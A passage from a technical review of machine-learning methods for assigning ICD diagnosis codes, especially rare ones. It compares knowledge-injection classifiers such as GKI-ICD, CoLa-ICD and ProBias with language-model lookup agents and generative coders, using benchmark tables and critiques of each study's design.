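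Many synonyms add little information. For instance, two UMLS synonyms for urea cycle disorder differ mainly in their endings, "unspecified" and "nos" (not otherwise specified). *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* found such repetition even after adding terms from Wikidata and Wikipedia, so its model selects a small, varied subset of synonyms for each code.

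Other researchers used relations between codes. *Rare Codes Count* (2023) uses a relation-enhanced encoder, which adds information from related codes to each code's representation. CoRelation (2024) builds a small graph for each note, linking broad disease categories to the codes that look most likely.

### GKI-ICD: descriptions as training text

Many of these models need a special component for each kind of knowledge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding*, avoid this by turning the knowledge into extra training text. For each training note, their program builds a "guideline" from all the note's codes. It picks a random synonym for each code and adds the headings above it in the hierarchy, which for unspecified septicaemia are "other bacterial diseases" and "infectious and parasitic diseases". It then shuffles the codes and joins everything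 into one text.

The model, GKI-ICD, trains on the note and the guideline together by minimizing

$$L = L_{\text{note}} + L_{\text{guideline}} + \lambda L_{\text{sim}}.$$

The first two terms are the usual binary cross-entropy. The third is small when attention extracts similar vectors for the same code from the note and from the guideline. The model doesn't need guidelines after training, so coding a new note takes no extra computation.

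On MIMIC-III codes with one to ten training cases, GKI-ICD's micro-F1 was 0.132, compared with 0.029 for PLM-CA. For codes with more than 500 cases, the two models were almost equal. Each guideline has the same codes as its note, so the method leaves the class priors unchanged. GKI-ICD probably does better on rare codes because it learns more about their wording, although the guidelines also double the number of training texts.

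Across all codes, GKI-ICD's macro-F1 rose from 10.9% without guidelines to 11.8% with descriptions only. Adding either synonyms or headings raised it to 12.3%, and using both gave no further gain. PLM-CA's macro-F1 was 10.3%, lower than GKI-ICD's even without guidelines, so part of GKI-ICD's lead comes from other changes, such as longer inputs and stronger protection against overfitting.

GKI-ICD helps less with codes that have no training notes. It writes guidelines only for the code sets of real patients, so these codes never appear in a guideline.

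### How CoLa-ICD works

CoLa-ICD, which Cheng and colleagues released in August 2026, combines synonyms and relations with a training loss that separates similar codes.

The method starts with a fixed-length list of terms for each code. The description and some of the synonyms come from UMLS. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, adds abbreviations, short phrases as doctors would write them and longer definitions. The prompt forbids adding other diagnoses or ambiguous abbreviations. Cheng and colleagues compared five sets of generated terms on MIMIC-III validation notes and kept the one with the best macro-F1. SapBERT, a language model trained to give medical synonyms similar vectors, encodes each term.

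Next, the program links codes that occur together in the training records. Raw counts would link almost everything to common codes such as high blood pressure. CoLa-ICD instead uses positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which measures how much more often two codes occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PPMI}(i,j) = \max\left(\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},\; 0\right).$$

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 records have urea cycle disorder, and that four of the ten also have each of two common conditions:

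| Other code | Records with it | Shared records | Expected by chance | PPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 40,000 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Acidosis | 5,000 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| An unrelated rare code | 3 | 1 | 0.0003 | 8.1 |

PPMI removes the uninformative link to high blood pressure and keeps the medically sensible one to acidosis. One weakness appears in the last row, where a single shared patient produces the strongest link.

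CoLa-ICD keeps only the ten strongest links for each code. If a code appears in only one training record, its PPMI with another code on that record is $\log(N/n_j)$, where $N$ is the number of records and $n_j$ is the number with the other code. Its ten links therefore go to the ten rarest other codes on that record, whether or not they are medically related.

A graph neural network then mixes each code's term vectors with those of its neighbours, using the matrix

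$$\hat{A} = D^{-1/2}(A + I)\,D^{-1/2}.$$

$A$ contains the links between codes, $I$ adds each code's link to itself, and $D$ scales down codes with many or strong links. If $A$ keeps the PPMI values as weights, as the formula implies, then before scaling, a code's own terms have a weight of 1 and the unrelated code in the table has a weight of 8.1. The network's learned weights may correct this, but the risk is greatest for codes with the fewest records.

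CoLa-ICD then searches the note much as MSMN does, using each term as a separate query. It joins the results into one evidence vector $f_i$ for the code, and a small network computes the code's probability from this vector.

The last component, a contrastive loss, applies only during training. For each code on a note, it pulls $f_i$ towards the code's own label vector $p_i$, which comes from the graph, and pushes it away from the label vectors of other codes:

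$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(f_i,\,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in P} e^{\mathrm{sim}(f_i,\,p_j)/\tau}}.$$

Here sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is 0.1. The set $P$ contains the note's own codes and 128 wrong ones. Of the wrong codes, 38 are hard negatives, whose label vectors are most similar to the evidence, and the other 90 are random.

Suppose the evidence has a similarity of 0.6 with the right code, 0.5 with every hard negative and 0 with the random negatives. Ignoring the patient's other codes, the right code contributes about 400 to the sum in the denominator, the hard negatives together 5,640 and the random negatives 90. Training can therefore reduce the loss mainly by separating the right code from the codes it most resembles. The full training objective adds this loss, with a weight of 0.05, to the usual cross-entropy.

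### Gains and ablations

CoLa-ICD had the highest micro-F1 in every frequency group on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and its lead over GKI-ICD was largest for rare codes. The table shows the results for ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV.

| Training cases per code | MSMN | GKI-ICD | CoLa-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 0.618 | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| 101–500 | 0.451 | 0.466 | 0.498 |
| 51–100 | 0.354 | 0.398 | 0.426 |
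| 11–50 | 0.272 | 0.303 | 0.359 |
| 1–10 | 0.095 | 0.127 | 0.204 |

For the rarest codes, CoLa-ICD had an F1 of 0.204, compared with 0.023 for PLM-CA. That is a large improvement, but CoLa-ICD still either missed most cases or raised a great many false alarms. If it made as many false alarms as misses, it found about 20% of the cases.

Overall macro-F1 on these codes rose from 0.069 for GKI-ICD to 0.108. Chen and colleagues report that only 9,159 of the 26,096 ICD-10 codes appear in the test notes of the usual split. If the other codes are given an F1 of zero, even a perfect model would score only 0.35, which partly explains the low result.

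Cheng and colleagues also removed parts of CoLa-ICD to see how much each contributes. All scores are averages of ten training runs.

| Version, MIMIC-IV ICD-10 | Micro-F1, 1–10 cases | Macro-F1, all codes |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.204 | 0.108 |
| No co-occurrence graph | 0.181 | 0.091 |
| No contrastive loss | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| Descriptions and Gemini's terms | 0.173 | 0.083 |
| Descriptions and UMLS synonyms | 0.171 | 0.086 |
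| Descriptions only | 0.155 | 0.070 |

The extra terms contribute the most and the graph the least. UMLS synonyms alone raise the score on rare codes by 0.016 and Gemini's terms alone raise it by 0.018, but using both raises it by 0.049, so the two sources probably cover different wording.

The main ablation labels its last row "without knowledge injection", but that version still uses the official descriptions. Its score of 0.155 is already higher than GKI-ICD's. Cheng and colleagues did not test a version without descriptions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain over PLM-CA comes from the descriptions rather than the rest of the design.

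### ProBias: links from common codes to rare ones

In CoLa-ICD's graph, information can also flow from a rare code to a common one, although it is of little use for the common code. ProBias, which Chen and colleagues proposed in November 2025, only allows information to flow from common codes to rare ones. It treats codes with fewer than ten training cases as rare on MIMIC-III and the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV.

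The strength of a link depends on how often patients with the rare code $r$ also have the common code $c$:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{N_{r \cap c}}{N_r}.$$

In the earlier example, four of the ten patients with urea cycle disorder have acidosis, so the probability is 0.4. ProBias sorts these probabilities into ten groups and learns a number $b$ for each group. It adds this number to the attention score, which determines how much of the common code's vector flows into the rare code's:

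$$\text{score}(r,c) = \frac{q_r \cdot k_c}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{\text{group}(r,c)}.$$

Here $q_r$ and $k_c$ are projections of the two codes' vectors and $d$ is their length. Codes that never occur together exchange no information. The initial vectors come from code descriptions generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. These descriptions include typical complications and underlying causes.

Macro-F1 was higher than that of the best earlier model in the comparison on all three datasets:

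| Dataset | Best earlier model | ProBias |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, ICD-9 | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| MIMIC-IV, ICD-9 | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| MIMIC-IV, ICD-10 | 6.3% | 7.7% |

A stepwise test on MIMIC-III supports the design. Macro-F1 was 11.8% with simple links in both directions. It rose to 12.4% with links in only one direction, then to 13.3% with the probabilities added, and finally to 14.2% with GPT-4o's descriptions in place of the code names.

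Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for rare codes, so part of the gain could have come from medium-frequency codes. They also stopped training at the best validation macro-F1, which may favour ProBias over the published results of older models.

The comparison leaves out GKI-ICD, which has a macro-F1 of 12.3% on MIMIC-III. CoLa-ICD scores lower than ProBias on MIMIC-III, at 13.5%, but higher on ICD-10 (10.8% against 7.7%). This rough ranking is uncertain because the two groups may calculate macro-F1 differently. On the ICD-9 part of MIMIC-IV, MSMN's macro-F1 is 27.7% in Cheng's results and 13.9% in Chen's, although its micro-F1 is almost the same in both.

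The conditional probabilities are also very imprecise for the many codes with few training notes. If a code has one training note, every code that appears with it has a probability of 1. With three notes, the only possible values above zero are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. ProBias can therefore hardly distinguish a typical companion of these codes from one that appeared by chance.

A generated description can also differ from the way coders use a code. GPT-4o describes urea cycle disorders as genetic conditions. But Chen's example patient with this code is a woman whose ammonia and valproic acid levels were falling, and valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, can raise ammonia by itself. The printed extract doesn't show what caused her high ammonia. If coders also use the code for high ammonia from other causes, a purely genetic description will mislead the model about which patients have the code.

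### Predicting a code from its companions

Relations between codes can help a model find relevant words in the text. For example, a link to acidosis may help it learn that words about blood chemistry are relevant to urea cycle disorder. But the model may also use these relations as a shortcut, assigning a rare code because the codes that usually occur with it are present. Uneven case counts already encourage this shortcut.

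A common code that often accompanies a rare disease is very weak evidence for that disease. In the example, only 4 of the 5,000 patients with acidosis (0.08%) have urea cycle disorder. ProBias instead uses the probability that a patient with urea cycle disorder has acidosis, which is 40%. That helps describe the rare disease but not decide who has it. A link between two rare codes can look strong but depend on a single person, as when one of three patients with the first code also has the second.

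CoLa-ICD's contrastive loss may offer some protection against bias toward common diseases. The set $P$ includes the patient's other codes, so the loss pushes the evidence for a rare code away from the labels of the other codes on the same note. The graph has the opposite effect because it makes the labels of linked codes more alike.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether CoLa-ICD relies on specific passages. For each code they examined, they deleted the five consecutive tokens with the most attention and measured how far the code's predicted probability fell. They compared this drop with the drop from deleting five random tokens.

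| Version and codes | Drop, most-attended passage | Drop, random passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, all codes | 0.097 | 0.023 | 0.074 |
| Full model, rare codes | 0.113 | 0.037 | 0.076 |
| No graph, rare codes | 0.075 | 0.029 | 0.046 |

The passages that the model attends to clearly affect its predictions, and they affect them more with the graph than without it. This is some evidence that the graph doesn't make the model ignore the note.

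However, the test doesn't check what the deleted passage was about. If the model assigned a rare kidney disease because the note mentions dialysis, deleting "dialysis" would lower the probability just as deleting the name of the disease should. Deleting random passages also lowers the probability of rare codes by a surprisingly large amount, 0.037 on average. Five tokens are only about 0.25% of a typical summary, so this drop suggests that almost any change to the text can disturb these predictions.

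The patient who drank bleach is a more direct example. CoLa-ICD gave the most weight to the words about drinking bleach for the toxic effect of a caustic substance, and picked out "suicidal attempt" for self-inflicted poisoning. The model matched two rare codes on the same record to different and sensible evidence, which it could hardly have learned to do from the labels alone. But this is one example that the researchers selected.

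Shortcuts can also arise without a graph. GKI-ICD does not use one, but Cheng and colleagues blame co-occurrence for its misplaced attention to "antrum" in the endoscopy note.

A stronger test would delete every mention of the rare disease but keep its usual companions. If the model still assigned the code, it would be relying on the companions. Researchers could also compare recall for patients with and without the companions, and count false alarms among patients who have the companions but not the disease. Neither Cheng's nor Chen's group reports such results.

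## Language models that look codes up

All the classifiers described so far learn from notes that hospital staff have already coded, even when they also use descriptions or synonyms. Human coders can code a disease they have never seen by looking it up, and a general large language model can do the same. When it does, how often a code appears in local records has no direct effect on whether the model finds it.

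*From Documents to Spans* describes the three official references that coders use. The Alphabetic Index leads from a clinical term, or a variant of it, to candidate codes. The Tabular List arranges the codes in a hierarchy and notes what each one includes and excludes. The coding guidelines give the rules for choosing and combining codes, and the American version is 115 pages long. Coders need all three. Sepsis, for example, appears 39 times across several chapters, and Motzfeldt and colleagues point out that the index gives one code for it under anthrax (A22.7) and another under complications of a procedure (T81.44). The index also doesn't always lead to the most specific code, so coders have to check the Tabular List.

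A language model that codes by lookup follows much the same steps:

1. It extracts the conditions in the note that might need a code.
2. It searches the index for each of them.
3. It reads the candidate entries in the Tabular List, along with neighbouring codes.
4. It checks the candidates against the note and the guidelines, then submits those that fit.

Eng and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 coded the note of a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen. The discharge diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis", and the history included sleep apnoea. The model searched the index for all three conditions, browsed the codes for acute appendicitis, and chose K35.80 because the note did not mention peritonitis. It then looked up the guideline on uncertain diagnoses, which requires hospital coders to treat both sides of a "vs" as confirmed, and coded both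 colitis and appendicitis. It did not code the raised white cell count because it treated it as part of the inflammation. The process took 14 tool calls and 80 seconds. The official record includes the model's codes for colitis and appendicitis but not its code for sleep apnoea.

### Recalling codes from memory

The simpler approach is to show a model the note and ask for the codes. The model then has to reproduce codes exactly from a list of more than 70,000, and one wrong digit gives a different code or one that doesn't exist. In 2024, Ali Soroush and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that large language models were poor medical coders. According to Li, Wang and Yu's summary of the finding in *Exploring LLM Multi-Agents for ICD Coding* (2024), the models seemed to understand the codes' general meaning but tended to make up key details.

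Those models are now old, but small models still do very badly when they assign codes from memory. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, without special training, Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, reached a micro-F1 of at most 3.0% on the more frequent ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV. Larger recent models recall common codes fairly well but still have trouble with rare ones.

LLM-codex was one of two early systems that got better results on rare diseases by adding checks to GPT-4's answers. Yang, Batra and colleagues (2023) built it after noticing that GPT-4 assigned far too many codes, and described it in *Surpassing GPT-4 Medical Coding with a Two-Stage Approach*. GPT-4 reads a summary in segments, proposes codes and picks out the sentences that support them. A small neural network, trained on coded notes, then decides which proposals to keep. On a set of rare-disease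 codes in MIMIC-III, LLM-codex had a micro-F1 of 30.2%, compared with 17.3% for MSMN, the synonym-matching classifier.

Li and colleagues instead had GPT-4 play five roles. In the first version, a coder proposed codes, a reviewer corrected them, a physician and a patient could object, and an adjustor settled disputes. The second version, in which the physician also did the coding, reached 37.6% on the same kind of test. But asking GPT-4 five times and taking the most consistent answer gave 33.1%, so most of the advantage over the older classifiers came from GPT-4.

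These tests were small and much easier than real coding. The codes had about five training notes each, and Li's models chose from a list of 50 candidates. Li's macro-F1 scores are also hard to interpret. One version scored 88.1% although fewer than a fifth of the codes it assigned were right. That could happen if codes with no true cases and no predictions count as perfect.

### Code Like Humans

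Motzfeldt and colleagues presented Code Like Humans in 2025 as the first system able to assign any of the 70,000 American diagnosis codes. It follows a procedure that the British National Health Service teaches its coders. The same language model performs all four stages, with different instructions for each:

1. The evidence extractor copies out passages that might justify a code. For each passage, a search program finds the ten index terms closest in meaning.
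2. The index navigator picks the terms that fit, which gives a first list of candidate codes.
3. The tabular validator takes the candidates, usually one ICD chapter at a time, and compares them with the note and that chapter's guidelines, about three pages on average.
4. The code reconciler reads the instructional notes for the remaining codes, removes codes that exclude each other and puts the rest in order.

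Motzfeldt and colleagues tested the system on MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III records in which professional coders marked the text that supports each code. The table shows the largest version, which uses an open model with 235 billion parameters.

| After stage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence extractor | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Index navigator | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Tabular validator | 0.34 | 0.47 |
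| Code reconciler | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The first stage loses the most codes. It often misses abbreviations such as "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke), remarks such as "quit smoking" and drug names that imply a condition. Searches for tumours, injuries and external causes did poorly even when they used the passages that professional coders had marked, so better extraction alone would not solve the problem.

The claim that Code Like Humans does better on rare codes is based on its macro-F1 of 0.28, against 0.25 for PLM-ICD. This is modest evidence, since macro-F1 also depends on codes that aren't rare. PLM-ICD had the higher micro-F1, 0.48 against 0.43. Both systems chose from only about 1,000 codes in this comparison. When a smaller version of Code Like Humans had to search all 70,000, its macro-F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.14. On the other hand, PLM-ICD had trained on notes from the same hospital, which probably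 helped it.

Looking codes up doesn't guarantee a better result than recalling them. In *KREL*, a later comparison, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on the full code list. On MDACE, Code Like Humans had a micro-F1 of 0.29, slightly below the 0.30 that GPT-4o got from memory. On 500 MIMIC-IV notes the gap was wider, 0.25 against 0.31.

The KREL system also looks codes up but scored 0.51 on MDACE and 0.39 on MIMIC-IV. It first rewrites each condition in ICD style, so "CKD stage 3b" becomes "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b". It then searches down the code hierarchy, following many branches at once so it doesn't discard the right family too early. A second model ranks the results, and GPT-4o makes the final choice.

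| KREL on MDACE | Codes per note | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 467 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| After ranking | 49 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| After the final check | 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Rewriting the conditions matters most for recall. When Chen and colleagues replaced this step with an ordinary tool for finding medical terms, recall fell from 0.53 to 0.19. They don't report separate scores for rare codes, but they warn that a code missing from the search results can hardly be recovered later, especially if it is rare or very specific.

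### A test by code frequency

The best evidence on rare codes comes from a September 2026 study in which Eng and colleagues tested PLM-ICD on 150 MIMIC-IV notes. They chose 50 notes for each of three levels of rarity, based on each note's rarest code. Together the notes have 233 cases of rare codes (up to 100 training cases), 660 of uncommon codes (101 to 1,000) and 1,403 of common ones.

The tests covered PLM-ICD and two kinds of lookup system. The first, CodeSeeker from Code Like Humans, is a workflow that always runs its stages in the same order. The second is an agent, a language model that chooses which reference to consult next. Eng's agent can search the index and special tables, browse related codes and read the guidelines, but it can submit only codes that an earlier search has returned.

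| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| CodeSeeker, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| CodeSeeker, GPT-5.2 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.436 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 |
| Agent, Mistral Large 3 | 0.209 | 0.275 | 0.485 |

With Claude Opus 4.6, CodeSeeker does almost as well on rare codes as on common ones, which is expected because it doesn't learn from local case counts. PLM-ICD is still better on common codes, but only by 0.05.

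The comparison is a little unfair to PLM-ICD because Eng and colleagues gave it a single threshold of 0.45, chosen for the best micro-F1 over all codes. A lower threshold for rare codes would probably have raised its score on them, but it seems unlikely to close a gap of 0.33. Eng and colleagues also didn't test newer classifiers such as CoLa-ICD.

CodeSeeker's score on rare codes depends heavily on the language model, falling from 0.560 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.341 with GPT-5.2. Newer models are now in use, so these scores may understate what lookup can achieve. Corti's *Symphony for Medical Coding* also presents a successor to Code Like Humans. Rerunning Eng's test with current models would show how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much from the procedure.

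The fixed workflow beats the free agent by a surprisingly large margin on rare codes when both use Claude Opus 4.6. Eng and colleagues don't isolate the cause. One possible cause is their instruction to prefer the less specific code when in doubt between sibling codes. Unspecified codes are often common, so this rule could favour common codes much as a learned prior does.

### With and without the references

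To find out what the references contribute, Eng and colleagues had three models code the same notes without any tools.

| Model | Rare, with tools | Rare, without | Common, with tools | Common, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.182 | 0.577 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.281 | 0.153 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.554 | 0.513 |

The tools roughly double F1 on rare codes and make little difference on common ones. A language model working from memory is therefore also biased toward common codes, presumably because they appeared more often in its training text, although nobody has measured those frequencies.

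Most of the gain for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from fewer false alarms. Judging by its precision and recall, when working from memory it found about 75 of the 233 rare cases and raised about 516 false alarms. With the tools, it found 93 and raised about 200. Some of the false alarms from memory were probably codes that don't exist, which the tools rule out.

Searches by Claude Opus 4.6 returned roughly 450 codes per note. The model submitted 2.8% of them, and just over half of those were correct. It can confirm that a code exists and check what it covers by reading its entry in the Tabular List, but it still has to judge whether the condition affected the patient's care enough to need a code. Correct codes tended to appear earlier in the search than wrong ones, so Eng and colleagues suggest using that order to filter the results.

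### Injuries and their causes

CodeSeeker's good results do not extend to injuries. An American record of a fracture after a fall may need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place where it happened. The first two codes must also end in the same character, which shows the stage of treatment. Eng and colleagues collected 153 notes with such codes and scored the systems on the 480 injury and external-cause codes in them.

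| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |

Eng and colleagues attribute CodeSeeker's scores to its fixed search, which doesn't retrieve the linked codes for causes and places. This can't fully explain the scores, because the test also includes the codes for the injuries themselves. Motzfeldt found that searches for injury terms do poorly even from well-chosen passages, which may explain the rest.

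The agent does much better because it can search a separate index of external causes, but it often searches the index too little. Among the codes that agents missed, 66% of injury codes and 83% of place codes never appeared in any search result. Place codes are easy to miss because the need for them usually comes from the guidelines rather than the note.

PLM-ICD has the best score on the common codes in this group, even though it doesn't use the guidelines. It was trained on thousands of records in which coders added these codes, so it learned to add them too. Case counts help here, and a system that only looks codes up doesn't have them.

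*LearnActCoder* is designed to pass on such habits without retraining a model. GPT-5 codes 25 notes, and the system compares those codes with the official ones and writes short lessons from the mistakes. Lessons about missed codes go to a GPT-5 coder, and lessons about false alarms go to a GPT-5 judge that reviews the coder's work. On 250 other MIMIC-IV notes, the lessons raised precision from 36.1% to 40.3% but lowered recall from 48.0% to 44.8%, and F1 hardly changed. The study does not report separate scores for rare codes. Since 25 notes contain only a few hundred codes, most of them common, the lessons probably contain little about any particular rare disease.

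### Training a model to write codes

A hospital can also train a language model on its own coded notes to write out codes without looking them up. The model's performance on a code then depends again on how many training cases have that code. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, such training raised Qwen3-4B's micro-F1 on MIMIC-IV from at most 3.0% to 58.7%, close to PLM-ICD's 59.6%. Its macro-F1 was further behind, at 21.2% against 23.7%. A generative model has to produce a rare code without being given it as an option, whereas PLM-ICD computes a score for every code.

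The training goal can worsen the bias toward common diseases. After ordinary training on notes and codes, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and learns to favour those with the higher F1 for the note. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised micro-F1 from 49.5% to 53.3% but lowered macro-F1 from 11.8% to 10.8%. A variant that gave the model some of its previously missed codes as hints during training, favouring infrequent ones, raised macro-F1 to 12.3%.

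SemICD, which *Beyond ICD Codes* introduced in October 2026, changes what the model writes. ICD codes are awkward for a language model because they look nothing like ordinary text and their order doesn't always match their meaning. SemICD gives each code a new identifier based on its meaning:

1. The program writes a profile of each code, with its description, synonyms and place in the hierarchy.
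2. An embedding model turns each profile into a vector.
3. A clustering program divides the vectors into up to 128 groups, then divides each group twice more in the same way.
4. The three group numbers form the identifier. If two codes end up with the same numbers, each gets an extra token.

Acute systolic heart failure (I50.21) is assigned the identifier 40–109–0, acute diastolic heart failure (I50.31) is 40–109–1, and chronic systolic heart failure (I50.22) is 40–110–0. The model learns to write these identifiers for each note. It also learns to convert profiles into identifiers and back, so it gets some training even on codes that have no training notes. During use, the program allows only valid identifiers and translates them into ICD codes.

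| Model | Macro-F1 with ICD codes, MIMIC-IV | Macro-F1 with SemICD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0% | 12.2% |

Macro-F1 improved for all four models, and micro-F1 rose as well. The meaning of the identifiers seems to matter, because shuffling them among the codes lowered Qwen3-0.6B's macro-F1 from 8.1% to 6.4%.

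The rarest codes gained the least. For codes with one to ten training cases, Qwen3-0.6B's micro-F1 rose from 3.5% to 4.2%, compared with a rise from 16.0% to 19.0% for codes with 11 to 50. The way the model computes probabilities suggests a reason. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the three parts of the identifier for code $c$, the probability of writing it is

$$p(c \mid x) = p(s_1 \mid x)\; p(s_2 \mid s_1, x)\; p(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2, x).$$

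Suppose a code is on 10 of 100,000 notes, and the group of codes that share the first two numbers of its identifier is on 1,000. The model can learn to find the right group from all 1,000 notes, but it has only ten examples of the rare code from which to learn to separate it from the rest of the group. The prior is 1 in 100 for the group and 1 in 100 for the code within the group, so the code's overall prior is still 1 in 10,000.

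### Cost, speed and privacy

Looking codes up takes far more computing than running a trained classifier. PLM-ICD has about 340 million parameters and scores all its codes at once. Eng's agent took 204 seconds and 64 tool calls per note with Claude Opus 4.6, and 91 seconds and 59 calls with GPT-5.2. With Kimi K2.5 it took about six minutes, and 18% of the sessions failed. Yang and colleagues estimated in 2023 that LLM-codex cost $0.50 and took about 10 seconds per summary. All these times are shorter than the seven or eight minutes a Scottish coder spends on a case, although a person would still have to check the result.

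The classifier needs tens of thousands of coded notes and has to be retrained when the codes change, while a lookup system needs only the new edition of the index and guidelines. In principle, a lookup system could also search Orphanet's list of rare diseases.

A hospital can protect privacy more easily with a small classifier, which it can run on its own computers. The strongest language models usually run on the provider's servers, so the notes have to leave the hospital or go through a service it has approved. KREL searches and ranks on a single graphics card but sends the note to GPT-4o for the first and last steps. A hospital can run an open model itself, but the smaller ones do worse. On MDACE, Code Like Humans had a micro-F1 of 0.27 with a model of 8 billion parameters, 0.38 with 70 billion and 0.43 with 235 billion.

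### Combining the two

PLM-ICD and lookup have complementary strengths, so it makes sense to combine them. But Eng and colleagues found that the obvious method, giving the language model PLM-ICD's suggestions, can backfire. On its own, Claude Opus 4.6 made about 35 index searches per note and found 59% of the rare codes. With PLM-ICD's suggestions, it searched 31% less and its score on rare codes fell.

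Eng and colleagues explain that the model used its tool calls to check the suggestions instead. No session reached the limit of 200 calls, so the more likely reason is that the researchers had instructed it to use the suggestions as its main checklist and verify every one. A list from PLM-ICD leaves out many rare codes, so the model mostly checked codes that the classifier already handles well. Without the suggestions, GPT-5.2 searched less thoroughly and found 49% of the rare codes, and adding them improved its results.

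Another design uses the language model only as a filter. In *Integrating Agentic AI to Automate ICD-10 Medical Coding* (2025), PLM-ICD proposes 15 codes for each of 19,801 MIMIC-IV summaries, and a language model accepts or rejects them. This can raise precision, but it can't recover a rare code that PLM-ICD left off the list.

*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* suggests having the classifier produce a longer list of codes for the language model to check and complete. That could work if the classifier ranks rare codes fairly well. A specificity of 99.9% means about 18 wrong codes per note, which is too many for a final answer but probably few enough to check, since KREL's last step already checks up to 50 candidates.

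On present evidence, the safest option is to run the two systems separately, taking common codes from PLM-ICD and all others from CodeSeeker. Because Eng and colleagues count false alarms by the code assigned, this would give the better of the two scores in every group on their 150 notes. Injury and external-cause codes would need a separate rule, since CodeSeeker misses nearly all of them. A hospital would still have to pay for a language model to read every note, because it can't know in advance which patients have a rare code.

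## Rare diseases in language models that diagnose

Looking up codes works when the record names the disease, but a model that diagnoses has only the patient's findings. General language models learn medicine mostly from published text rather than from one hospital's notes, so that hospital's case counts don't necessarily bias them. These models still do much worse on the rarest diseases, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured, and researchers disagree about its cause.

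### ClinicalBERT and a search of the literature

In *Retrieval-Based Diagnostic Decision Support* (2024), Abdullahi, Mercurio and colleagues compared a classifier trained on hospital notes with a program that searches medical journals. They used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and kept only the first-listed diagnosis of each stay. This gave 2,634 diagnoses, 902 of which had a single note. They set those 902 notes aside for testing. They then trained ClinicalBERT, a language model pretrained on clinical text, on the other 1,732 diagnoses and weighted the loss to offset the imbalance.

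The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A note counts as 1 if the model ranks the right diagnosis first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

| Training notes per diagnosis | ClinicalBERT's mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.08 |
| 11–50 | 0.33 |
| 51–100 | 0.49 |
| 101–250 | 0.52 |
| 251–500 | 0.57 |
| 501–750 | 0.44 |
| More than 750 | 0.41 |

A score of 0.08 could mean that the right diagnosis always ranks 12th or 13th, or that it ranks first for 8% of notes and far down the list for the rest. Either way, the model performed poorly on diagnoses with few notes despite the weights. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute the drop above 500 notes to diagnoses with similar symptoms.

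Their search program, CliniqIR, needs no training notes:

1. It extracts the medical terms from the patient's note.
2. It uses them to search 33 million PubMed entries and takes the 100 best-matching abstracts.
3. It counts how many of these abstracts mention each condition, and gives less weight to conditions that appear in abstracts of every kind.
4. It ranks the conditions and drops any that are not among the study's diagnoses.

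CliniqIR did better than ClinicalBERT on diagnoses with up to three training notes. With five notes, the better version of CliniqIR scored about the same as ClinicalBERT, and with more than five, ClinicalBERT scored higher. But CliniqIR scored only about 0.1 on most of these rare diagnoses, so it did better mainly because ClinicalBERT did so badly. Merging the two methods' ranked lists gave better overall results than either method alone.

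The test used finished discharge summaries as input, so it is closer to medical coding than to diagnosis. A second test used 30 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with no training notes. CliniqIR scored 0.35, while language models that matched each case to a list of disease names scored between 0.15 and 0.25.

Diagnosing by searching the medical literature introduces a different imbalance. CliniqIR did better on diagnoses with more abstracts, and its main results include only diagnoses with at least 100 abstracts. Journals have published thousands of articles on sarcoidosis, which is rare, but few on a broken breastbone. A method that relies on published text may therefore favour diseases that researchers write about often, whether or not they are common.

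### From less rare to ultra-rare

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,000 patients from a public collection of genetic diseases. Each record lists standardized findings, such as seizures or short stature, which a curator took from a published report after doctors had confirmed the diagnosis. The models did not see clinical notes. For each patient, they listed the five most likely diseases in order.

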